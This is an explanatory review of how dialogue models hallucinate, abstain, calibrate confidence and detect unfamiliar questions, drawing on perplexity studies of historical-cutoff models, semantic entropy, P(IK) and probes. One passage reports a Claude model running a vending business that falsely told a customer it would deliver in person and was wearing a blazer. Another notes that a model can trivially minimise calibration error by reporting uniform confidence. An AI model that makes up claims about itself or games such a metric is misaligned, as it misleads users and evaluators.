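# How dialogue models handle unfamiliar questions, admit what they do not know and keep a consistent persona

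## What counts as an unfamiliar question, and what a good answer looks like

A dialogue model is a language model trained to hold a conversation, usually as a helpful assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. People ask these models about everything, including things a given model has learned nothing about. The model sometimes admits that it does not know, but it often makes up a fluent, plausible answer, which researchers call a hallucination or a fabricated answer. A model playing a character has a related weakness. It may change the character's facts or manner as the conversation goes on, or show knowledge that the character shouldn't have.

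### Where the knowledge and the persona come from

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The result is a base model, which has not yet been taught to be an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, that predicting a novel or a forum thread well requires some model of the people in it, so a base model can already continue text in many different voices. Developers then fine-tune the base model on chosen examples, mostly conversations in which an assistant replies well. In reinforcement learning, usually the last stage, the model produces its own answers and training shifts it towards those that earn a higher reward.

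*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, for which the Allen Institute for AI has published every stage. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Two shorter rounds on selected text followed, then fine-tuning on example conversations, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. Building the larger version's base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about nine days. This split fits the usual view that a model learns most of its facts in pretraining and that the later stages mainly shape how it uses them. The pretraining text ends at some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff.

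A persona is the character a model presents: its stated facts, opinions, manner and limits. Training supplies a default persona, which instructions can add to or replace. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives an example in which a developer's message makes the model a customer service assistant for "Acme Corp" with no authority to give refunds. Marks and colleagues recall an early experiment in which fourteen sample conversations, placed ahead of the user's request, were enough on their own to get helpful replies from a base model.

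Answering factual questions honestly and keeping a consistent persona both depend on the model saying only what it has grounds to say. For a factual question, those grounds are what it learned in training and what the conversation supplies, while for a persona they are the description and what the character has said so far. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a small vending business that promised a customer delivery "in person" and claimed to be wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. This was both false and out of character for an AI system.

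### Questions outside the training data

"Which university did Ilse Torvand attend?" is an ordinary-looking question about an invented botanist. Whether a model can answer it depends on things a reader can't tell from the wording.

Suppose first that Torvand is real and that one page of a regional encyclopedia records her studies at Lund. The question then concerns an obscure fact, and models lack many of those. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, with one question per fact in Arabic and one in English, each asked eight times. It counted a fact as known if at least 75% of a model's answers were right, weakly known if at least 25% but less than 75% were, and unknown below that. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language. Even in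 the tenth of the collection with the most page views, each model had at least 58% unknown. The collection is deliberately hard, so these figures are a poor guide to how models do on everyday questions.

In principle, whether a question is unfamiliar depends on the model, but in practice models lack much of the same knowledge. Aijaz and colleagues used the facts one model didn't know to predict which facts a model from a different family wouldn't know, and the predictions were right 76% to 99% of the time. Those figures are less impressive than they look, because unknown facts were so common that predicting "unknown" for every fact would have been 4 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

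A model fails on "Which prize did Torvand win last month?" for another reason. The event came after its knowledge cutoff, so training on more of the older text would not help. The effective cutoff can also be earlier than the official one. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites work in which Llama 2 tended to give answers that were current in 2019, although its training text ran to 2022.

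In reality, there is no Ilse Torvand, so the original question is about an invented person. Researchers like such questions because they are easy to mark, since any information the model gives about an invented thing is a fabrication. *HalluLens* (2025) applies this rule to made-up animals, plants, medicines, businesses and events. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of real names and technical terms and threw out every result that occurred in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which left 62,411 inventions. One was the "Delta Air train crash", which Google's Gemma 3 12B placed in North Tarrytown, New York.

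Models went along with invented concepts more often when the question took their existence for granted. Six models did so in 16.2% of cases when Jung and Gonen asked whether the concept existed, and in 33.4% when they asked what it meant. Invented concepts are also a fair stand-in for obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models held back on invented concepts correlated much more strongly with the rate on rare real concepts (0.777) than with the rate on common ones (0.306), though the stronger correlation still leaves about two-fifths of the variation unexplained.

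A model can also know a fact but fail to give it when the question is worded differently. It may answer "Which university did Torvand attend?" correctly but fail when the same question is written as a crossword clue. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as inside a model's knowledge boundary if at least one wording gets the right answer with a probability above a set threshold. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can try every wording. Aijaz and colleagues argue that the facts they classed as unknown really are missing, because for 91% to 98% of them the right answer appeared in none of the eight attempts. But all eight attempts in a given language used the same wording, so a different one might have recovered some of the facts.

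Finally, a developer might instruct a model to play Torvand and describe her profession, her university and her dislike of travel. If a user asks whether she has a sister, neither pretraining nor the description can provide the answer. In a story, the model may give her a sister, as long as it stays consistent about this later. But a customer service assistant whose instructions leave out the returns policy shouldn't invent one, because the customer will act on the reply.

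Researchers call all of these cases out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data a model learned from, but the term is of little use unless one specifies which data. The obscure fact, the recent event and the invented botanist are outside the pretraining text, and "unfamiliar question" here means a question of that kind. The crossword clue is new only in form, and the sister is not mentioned in the persona description.

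### Questions nobody could answer

Even a perfectly informed model could not answer some questions. "Why did Torvand turn down the Nobel Prize in Botany?" has a false premise, because there is no such prize. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with missing information, in which a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog without mentioning its weight. Other questions have no known answer, such as how many moss species botanists will never find. *AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should abstain from answering, including questions of personal opinion and questions whose intent is unclear.

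Its remaining category is "stale" questions, whose answers have changed since the models were trained. They are unfamiliar to the model, but anyone with a newspaper could answer them, yet they are in the same collection as the question about the dog's dose. Such mixing is common, partly because the model should not answer confidently in either case. Separating the two kinds also takes more work. A question with a false premise is unanswerable for every model, so researchers can label it once, whereas for an obscure fact they have to find out what each model knows. The experiments of Aijaz and colleagues took almost 10,000 processor-hours. Some questions also belong to both groups, such as the one about the invented botanist, who is absent from the training text and whose university nobody could name.

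The distinction matters because a search engine can supply Lund but not the weight of somebody's dog. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes two kinds of uncertainty that match these cases. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training or a search can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself and remains however much the model learns.

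### The possible replies

Suppose again that Torvand exists and studied at Lund. These are the main replies a model could give when asked which university she attended.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Lund." |
| Fabricated answer | "She took her degree at Leiden." |
| Hedged answer | "I'm not certain, but possibly Lund." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the botanist, or someone else of that name?" |
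| Abstention | "I don't know where she studied", from a model that never learned it |
| Over-abstention | "I don't know where she studied", from a model that could have answered correctly |

The last two replies are identical, and only a separate test of the model's knowledge can tell them apart. Researchers often publish scores without running that test. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists a standard measure of over-abstention, which is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. "Answerable" here means that an answer exists. A model that never came across Torvand is right to say "I don't know", but the measure counts that reply as a fault.

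Hedged answers are harder to classify because researchers disagree on how to count them. The marking instructions in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) count any specific guess as a hallucination, even if it is hedged or correct. Those in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough doubt. The answer "possibly Lund" is therefore a hallucination under the first rule but could be an abstention under the second. As a result, two studies can report quite different hallucination rates for models that behave alike.

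The boundaries of abstention are also unclear. Wen and colleagues include refusals based on safety or other values, while Kirichenko and colleagues treat policy refusals separately. This report uses the narrower definition of Kirichenko and colleagues. A reply that abstains can still contain fabrication. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies by hand and found that 11 made false claims about something related. For example, a model might doubt that Torvand exists and then describe a colleague who doesn't exist either.

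The right reply depends on why the model can't answer directly. If it doesn't know a fact, it should abstain or look it up. If the question contains a false premise, the model should correct it. If the user left out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight, the model should ask for it.

### Calibration

A correct answer can be a lucky guess, so researchers compare a model's confidence with its accuracy over many answers. A model is calibrated when the two match. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

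The commonest measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ their average confidence. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

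$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose that a model answers five questions about Torvand.

| Question | Confidence | Right? | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| Year of birth | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| Subject of thesis | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| First species described | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| Present employer | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |

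One of the two answers at 0.9 is right, a gap of 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. Two of the three answers at 0.6 are right, a gap of about 0.067. Weighting these gaps by the number of answers gives an expected calibration error of $\frac{2}{5}(0.4)+\frac{3}{5}(0.067)=0.20$. The squared distances add up to 1.50, and dividing by the five answers gives a Brier score of 0.30.

A second model could give the same three right and two wrong answers, with a confidence of 0.6 in each. Its calibration error would be zero, because 60% of its answers are right, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can bring its calibration error close to zero in this way, by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The second model's Brier score is 0.24. A third model gives 0.8 for each right answer and 0.2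 for each wrong one. Its calibration error is 0.20, no better than the first model's, but its Brier score is only 0.04, and a developer who withheld every answer below 0.5 would remove only the two wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains the difference by splitting the Brier score into a part for calibration and a part for refinement, which rewards a model whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

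Five answers are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a model. With small samples, the bins are nearly empty and the calibration error can change a lot depending on the choice of bins, so *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also reports the Brier score. A poor Brier score, however, can reflect bad calibration, poor separation of right from wrong answers, or both.

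Either measure also needs a number for confidence, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe three ways to get one. The model can state its confidence ("I am 80% sure"), its behaviour can imply it through hedging or abstaining, or researchers can read the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. These can differ within a single model, and users normally see only the first two. The probabilities are the only signal that every language model has by construction, including base models not trained as assistants.

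## What language models do with unfamiliar questions before assistant training

Researchers can use a base model's probabilities to measure how expected a statement was before any assistant training. To learn whether those probabilities reflect knowledge, they also need to know what text the model was trained on. This is hard to determine for an ordinary model because its pretraining text covers much of the web. Assistants are harder still to study because their later training may have taught them when to say "I don't know".

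Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on text with a known boundary, such as text in one old language or everything printed before a certain year. A model trained only on text written up to 1930 has no information about the Berlin Wall. Researchers can test whether such a model assigns low probability to text about the Wall, and whether its replies give any sign that the subject is unfamiliar.

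### Perplexity

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it after reading the words before it, as *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) defines it. Perplexity is the average surprisal of a text, turned back from a logarithm into an ordinary number. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_{<i})\right)$$

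Suppose a model has read "Torvand" and gives the next three tokens, "studied", "at" and "Lund", probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02. Their product is 0.001, the cube root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 10. The perplexity would be the same if each token had been one of ten equally likely options. If "Lund" had a probability of 0.00002 instead, the perplexity would be 100.

Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes it a poor way to compare models with different vocabularies. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, use bits per byte instead. They add up the surprisal of the whole text, convert it to bits and divide by the text's length in bytes:

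$$\mathrm{BPB}=\frac{-\sum_{i}\log p(w_i\mid w_{<i})}{\ln 2\times \text{length in bytes}}$$

Rare words and an unusual style raise both numbers even when a statement is true, so neither number measures truth. For example, *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) reports that word frequency predicted the novelty of metaphors better than surprisal did across eight sizes of one model.

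### Real and invented history

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model, with 318 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese. This was China's literary language from antiquity to the early twentieth century. They removed every Latin letter and Arabic numeral from the text, then wrote three groups of 92 prompts:

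- Real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi.
- Invented events, such as Emperor Taizong ordering a general to conquer the Arab Empire.
- Half-invented events, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination, which he did in 1057, and presenting the art of flying, which he did not.

The average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones (2.39 times the figure for real events) and 132.8 for half-invented ones (4.24 times). These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Simple copying is also a very unlikely explanation, because no complete real prompt occurred more than once in the training text.

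Chen and colleagues suggest that the half-invented events scored highest because a familiar figure sets up expectations that the invented action breaks. But flying is also a stranger subject for a court history than a military campaign, no matter who does it. The groups differ in wording as well as truth, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The same comparison in English used GPT-2, a family of base models that OpenAI released in 2019, with 30 prompts in each group. The ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones rose from 1.70 in the smallest version to 2.51 in the largest. Of three Japanese models, only the largest gave invented events a higher perplexity than real ones. The two smaller models gave real events a higher perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that a model needs to be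 a certain size before it has learned enough history to tell real events from invented ones.

These differences are between averages, and individual statements overlap a great deal. The largest GPT-2 gave a perplexity of 7.9 to the claim that Napoleon was the first person to send an email, and 9.3 to the statement that the American colonies declared independence in 1776. Any perplexity cutoff low enough to make the model abstain on the false claim would also make it abstain on the true one. In the Chinese model, a broad set of ordinary classical prompts averaged 229, far higher than the invented history, which described its dynasties and generals in stock phrases. This overlap is one reason researchers look for clearer signals, such as by using probes to read a model's internal activity or comparing several answers to the same question.

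### Events after the cutoff

If a model's training text ends at a known date, researchers can also test the model on real events after that date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

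Descriptions of later events might be harder for any model to predict, so the test needs a modern model for comparison. Luo and colleagues included one when they tested their own model, TypewriterLM (cutoff 1913), and several others on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The base version of talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.61 on later ones, and TypewriterLM went from 1.24 to 1.60. A modern Llama model's score stayed fairly flat over the same centuries, which suggests that most of the rise occurs because the older models weren't trained on text about later events.

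The most careful test of this kind is in Classical Chinese. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. Liu tested it on annals compiled between 1914 and 1927, which narrate the years 1645 to 1911 in much the same style throughout, and divided its surprisal by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B. This relative surprisal was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820 (95% interval 1.33 to 1.44). The same ratio for four other modern models was between 0.99 and 1.01.

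The figure of 1.38 can't be compared directly with the 2.39 for invented history, because Liu compared surprisal, which is a logarithm, and Chen and colleagues compared perplexity. Taking logarithms of Chen and colleagues' average perplexities gives a ratio of only about 1.25.

Lüshi-1840's relative surprisal rises gradually, without a jump at 1840. It was 0.88 for the 1770s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 at the end of the annals. The rise starts early because the court chronicles that make up most of the late material stop in 1820, and officials compiled the next set only in 1856. To check this, Liu trained two smaller models, one on the same books and one with 2.7% more text, mostly later court records. The extra text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models scored almost the same up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

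So surprise depends partly on what a model has been trained on about a period, and partly on how familiar the writing style is. A third small model, trained without any book labelled as belonging to the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), was 17% more surprised by the years after 1840 than the model whose books ran to 1840. Neither was trained on text about those years, but the model with books up to 1840 was more used to Qing official prose. A similar familiarity with style could explain some of the gap in surprise between real and invented history.

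### How later text gets past a cutoff

A cutoff is only as reliable as the dates assigned to the texts. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. The corpus contained almost nothing from the Qing dynasty but had twentieth-century material scattered through it. When Liu gave the resulting model the Qing reign names up to the one current in 1840, its most probable next character was the first character of the next reign name, which dates from 1851.

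After rebuilding the corpus, Liu searched it for signs of late text other than those the cleaning rules had used. The search found notes dated 1914 and 1921, a medical classic with 2,741 comments by its 1924 editor, and at least four books that may be later than 1840. None of the tests on the model would have revealed this. The problem also affects the model of Chen and colleagues, whose text comes mainly from one of the same collections, because removing Latin letters and numerals does not remove modern notes written in Chinese. It is still safe to say that Su Shi's flight was invented, but it is less certain that the model's text contains no modern ideas.

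English archives have their own dating errors. Luo and colleagues found that their largest source could date a periodical by the year its series began. A volume describing the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 was included because it belonged to a series on mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the released version has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The filtering for talkie was imperfect, although Levine and colleagues call models of this type "contamination-free by construction".

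Such leaks are rare in direct questioning. Luo and colleagues asked each model what a named event was and when it happened. For events after the cutoff, no model gave both the right year and another correct detail more than 0.1% of the time. This is weak evidence that TypewriterLM learned little about later events, because it did so for at most 6.2% of events before its cutoff, and a model that rarely recalls the main content of its training data would also rarely recall a stray later text. The result is stronger evidence for the conversational version of talkie, which scored 34.5% on events before the cutoff and 0.0% on events after it.

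### What the models write

Higher perplexity doesn't make a base model's continuation more hesitant. The model continues a text the way similar texts usually continue, and few histories express doubt about what they have just stated. When Chen and colleagues prompted their model with text in which the explorer Zhang Qian brings the art of flight back from India, it continued with a delighted emperor handing out rewards. Asked what the internet is, it produced what reads like a Qing regulation on trial manufacture. The largest GPT-2 completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

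Chen and colleagues also counted how often the models expressed doubt, by generating 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and searching them for set phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". For the Chinese model, they did this at seven checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). These phrases appeared in 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of answers to familiar ones, although doubt is more appropriate when a question is unfamiliar.

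A polite convention in the classical texts could explain the reversal. An official answering a ruler often begins with "this foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy, then gives a long and confident answer. When a question has a familiar form, the model is more likely to produce that kind of passage, including its humble opening. A question about computers resembles nothing in the histories, so the model is less likely to use the phrase.

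The other models show no reversal, and no sign of hedging more when they should:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, invented ÷ real | Doubt, familiar questions | Doubt, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
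| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| Japanese, small | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Japanese, medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Japanese, large | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

None of the differences in how often the models express doubt, in English or Japanese, is statistically significant. The Japanese models' training text included Wikipedia, whose articles contain few hedges, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model expresses doubt. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size and language and were tested on different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

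A model can also give an unfamiliar word a meaning from its own period. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on texts from 1800 to 1875. It has no present-day definitions to suppress, unlike a modern model asked to speak as a Victorian. Given the word "computer", it wrote about an enlarged right lung "infiltrated with pus", and it continued "internet" with a remark about the sea. They call this "ontological repair", in which the model rebuilds an impossible concept from the ideas of its time. They suggest that the model linked computing to statistics, then to the statistics of births and deaths, and then to diseased lungs.

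It's an ingenious reading, but they didn't test whether the model's associations follow that path. About 7% of the documents are medical, so a continuation that had drifted off topic could easily turn into medical text. The model is also weak on facts from its own period. When Luo and colleagues asked it about 394 events before its cutoff, it got none fully right. On either reading, a user couldn't tell from the reply about the lung that the word was new to the model.

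### Does admitting ignorance need explicit training?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the ability to say "I don't know" doesn't come from learning to predict text and needs explicit training. Their results fit this, but the test was narrow. The largest model had 1.56 billion parameters, about an eighth of talkie's size. The keyword search misses doubt expressed in other words and treats the foolish minister's words as sincere. The seven checkpoints come from a single training run, so they aren't independent measurements, and Chen and colleagues themselves call the reversal suggestive. They also report that the gap between real and invented history grew during training, from a ratio of 1.21 to 1.50, while hedging stayed flat. But that gap is based on three prompts per group and was not statistically significant even at the end.

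The English test had only 30 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. GPT-2 XL, the largest model, did express doubt more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones (4.7% versus 2.7%), but the difference may well be due to chance.

Base models also often don't respond to a question by answering it. Luo and colleagues report that the base version of talkie gave the right year and a correct detail for only 2.9% of the events before its cutoff, against 34.5% for the conversational version. The conversational training used modern models, which may have passed on a few facts, but much of the improvement probably comes from knowledge that the base model already had and rarely put into an answer. If so, one reason models need training to admit ignorance is that they need training to answer questions at all.

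Evidence from larger models gives the conclusion some support. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with models at successive stages of later training. Overall, this training raised abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It did not help with questions that lacked necessary context, and the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered recall. The base model may still abstain on some unanswerable questions, since the comparison shows only that later training improves on it overall.

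A base model can become more likely to abstain when the prompt lists "Unknown" as a possible answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested this on versions of Olmo 3 7B. Adding the option raised the log-probability of "Unknown" by 5.4 in the base model and by 11.7 in the version fine-tuned on example conversations. This is poor evidence of self-knowledge, because when the experimenters replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean", models chose that word at a rate within 6.2 percentage points of the original.

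Chen and colleagues' explanation for the humble ministers also allows for a different result. If a base model picks up its hedging from the conventions of its training text, then text in which people say "I don't know" mainly when they don't know might teach it to do the same without assistant training. Chen and colleagues did not test such a corpus.

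## Signals inside a model that a question is unfamiliar

Perplexity differs between real and invented history only on average, so researchers have looked for clearer signals in the probability a model assigns to an answer, the agreement between its repeated answers and the network's internal activity.

Most of them score a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the signal gives more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The AUROC depends only on how the signal ranks answers, so the earlier model that gave 0.8 to every right answer and 0.2 to every wrong one would score 1, despite its calibration error of 0.20.

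### Token probabilities

The signal that takes the least extra computation is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, because the model already calculates it. But this probability depends on the wording of the answer as well as on uncertainty about the fact. For example, if the model is asked where someone studied and Lund is by far the most likely answer, the probability could still be split among "Lund", "Lund University" and "She studied at Lund".

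Lettered options remove this problem. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave base models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. Their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. People also rarely give a chatbot a list of options when they ask it a question.

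A wrong answer can also be as probable as a right one. *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, reports that token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and 0.51 on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers keep to a supplied text. The TruthfulQA result is unsurprising because a misconception that occurs often in the pretraining text will be a probable continuation.

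Fine-tuning can weaken the signal further. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) made small models abstain whenever they spread probability unusually widely over the possible answer tokens. They measured composite risk, the share of questions that a model either answers wrongly or abstains on after first answering correctly. The rule lowered composite risk by about 4 to 6 percentage points, but by at most 2.5 points in models fine-tuned for multiple-choice questions, because fine-tuning had made them more confident in general.

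### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model doesn't know where Torvand studied, it may name a different university when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) based a measure on this variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It is meant to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary and so change with the random numbers used to pick each token.

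They sample ten answers and use another language model to judge which ones mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. The probability of a meaning $c$ for a question $x$ is the total probability of the answers $s$ that express it, and semantic entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over meanings:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x)$$

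Nobody can list every possible answer, so the calculation uses the sampled ones and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. When a company doesn't reveal the probabilities, one can simply count the answers in each group, which works about as well. Suppose the model gives these ten answers about Torvand:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share $p$ | $-p\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lund | "Lund." "Lund University." "She studied at Lund." "At Lund, in Sweden." "The University of Lund." "Torvand went to Lund." | 0.6 | 0.31 |
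| Uppsala | "Uppsala." "Uppsala University." "She attended Uppsala." | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Leiden | "She took her degree at Leiden." | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had meant Lund, and 2.30 if they had named ten different universities. Entropy computed over the exact wording would be 2.30 in all three cases, as long as no two answers were worded identically.

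Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions without supplying any source text. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for the ordinary entropy of the token sequences. They also adapted it to longer text by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims and turning each claim into questions. Semantic entropy also did better on these claims than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

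The method misses any error that the model makes consistently. If a widely copied web page placed Torvand at Leiden, the model might answer "Leiden" ten times, which gives an entropy of 0. The grouping can also go wrong. In one reported example, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so the method flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service. High entropy also doesn't always mean ignorance, because a request to name any moss species has thousands of right answers.

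Generating ten answers to every question takes a lot of computation. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal ask each question only twice, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option the second time, and treat the model as abstaining if its choice changes. Across four small models and four tests, this cut wrong answers from 40.25% of questions to 20.12%. But the composite risk was 29.44%, which means that nearly a third of the abstentions replaced a right answer. The models rarely chose "I don't know" and mostly switched to another of the original options. The extra option may therefore work mainly by disturbing the model's choice, which an irrelevant word might also do.

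### A trained estimate of "do I know this?"

One can also show a model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues call the probability that the model assigns to "True" P(True). This measure improves with model size and when the prompt includes several of the model's other attempts. Farquhar and colleagues found that it had an AUROC of 0.698 in their tests. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) reports that models caught fewer false statements about the kinds of fact on which they gave fewer right answers, which is a weakness when questions are unfamiliar.

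A model estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without seeing a proposed answer. To train a model to do this, Kadavath and colleagues had it answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with the opposite label, so that the best prediction was two-thirds. They then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the label from the question.

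P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly, responds to information in the prompt. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed before the question, it was 78%, although the training to estimate P(IK) had included no such articles. P(IK) still predicts success, which is not strictly the same as knowledge. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random.

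P(IK) depends partly on what the individual model knows, but much of it seems to reflect how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models pretrained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. Each model's average was only six or seven percentage points higher on the questions it could answer.

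Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) report similar evidence in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. They trained models to estimate whether the evidence supplied with a question was enough for a right answer. They did this by training the probability that a model chooses to answer, rather than seek more information, to match the share of ten sampled answers that were right. An estimator built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on the success rates of another model, Kimi K2.6, predicted those rates at least as well as Kimi's own estimator did, as measured by the Brier score.

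Training made a large difference to the estimates. Some questions need three linked paragraphs to answer. With only the first two, the model succeeded just 6% of the time. The estimate was 0.71 without training and 0.16 with it. Without training, the estimate rose with every relevant paragraph, whether or not the question had become answerable.

### Probes

While a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token, its hidden activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns the list $h$ into a probability:

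$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to examples, such as answers they have marked as true or fabricated, without changing the language model. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters worked best in the middle-to-late layers, such as layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral.

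*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used probes to read models' activations just after the question, before any answer was written, and predict whether the answer would be right. The probes predicted this better than the models' stated confidence did. Other probes detect whether a question has an answer. Those in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) were 85–90% accurate on the reading-comprehension questions used to fit them.

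*PARALLAX* reran published detectors of this kind and found that five were near chance on every test. Two others, DRIFT and SAPLMA, had an average AUROC of about 0.88 over twelve models on one test.

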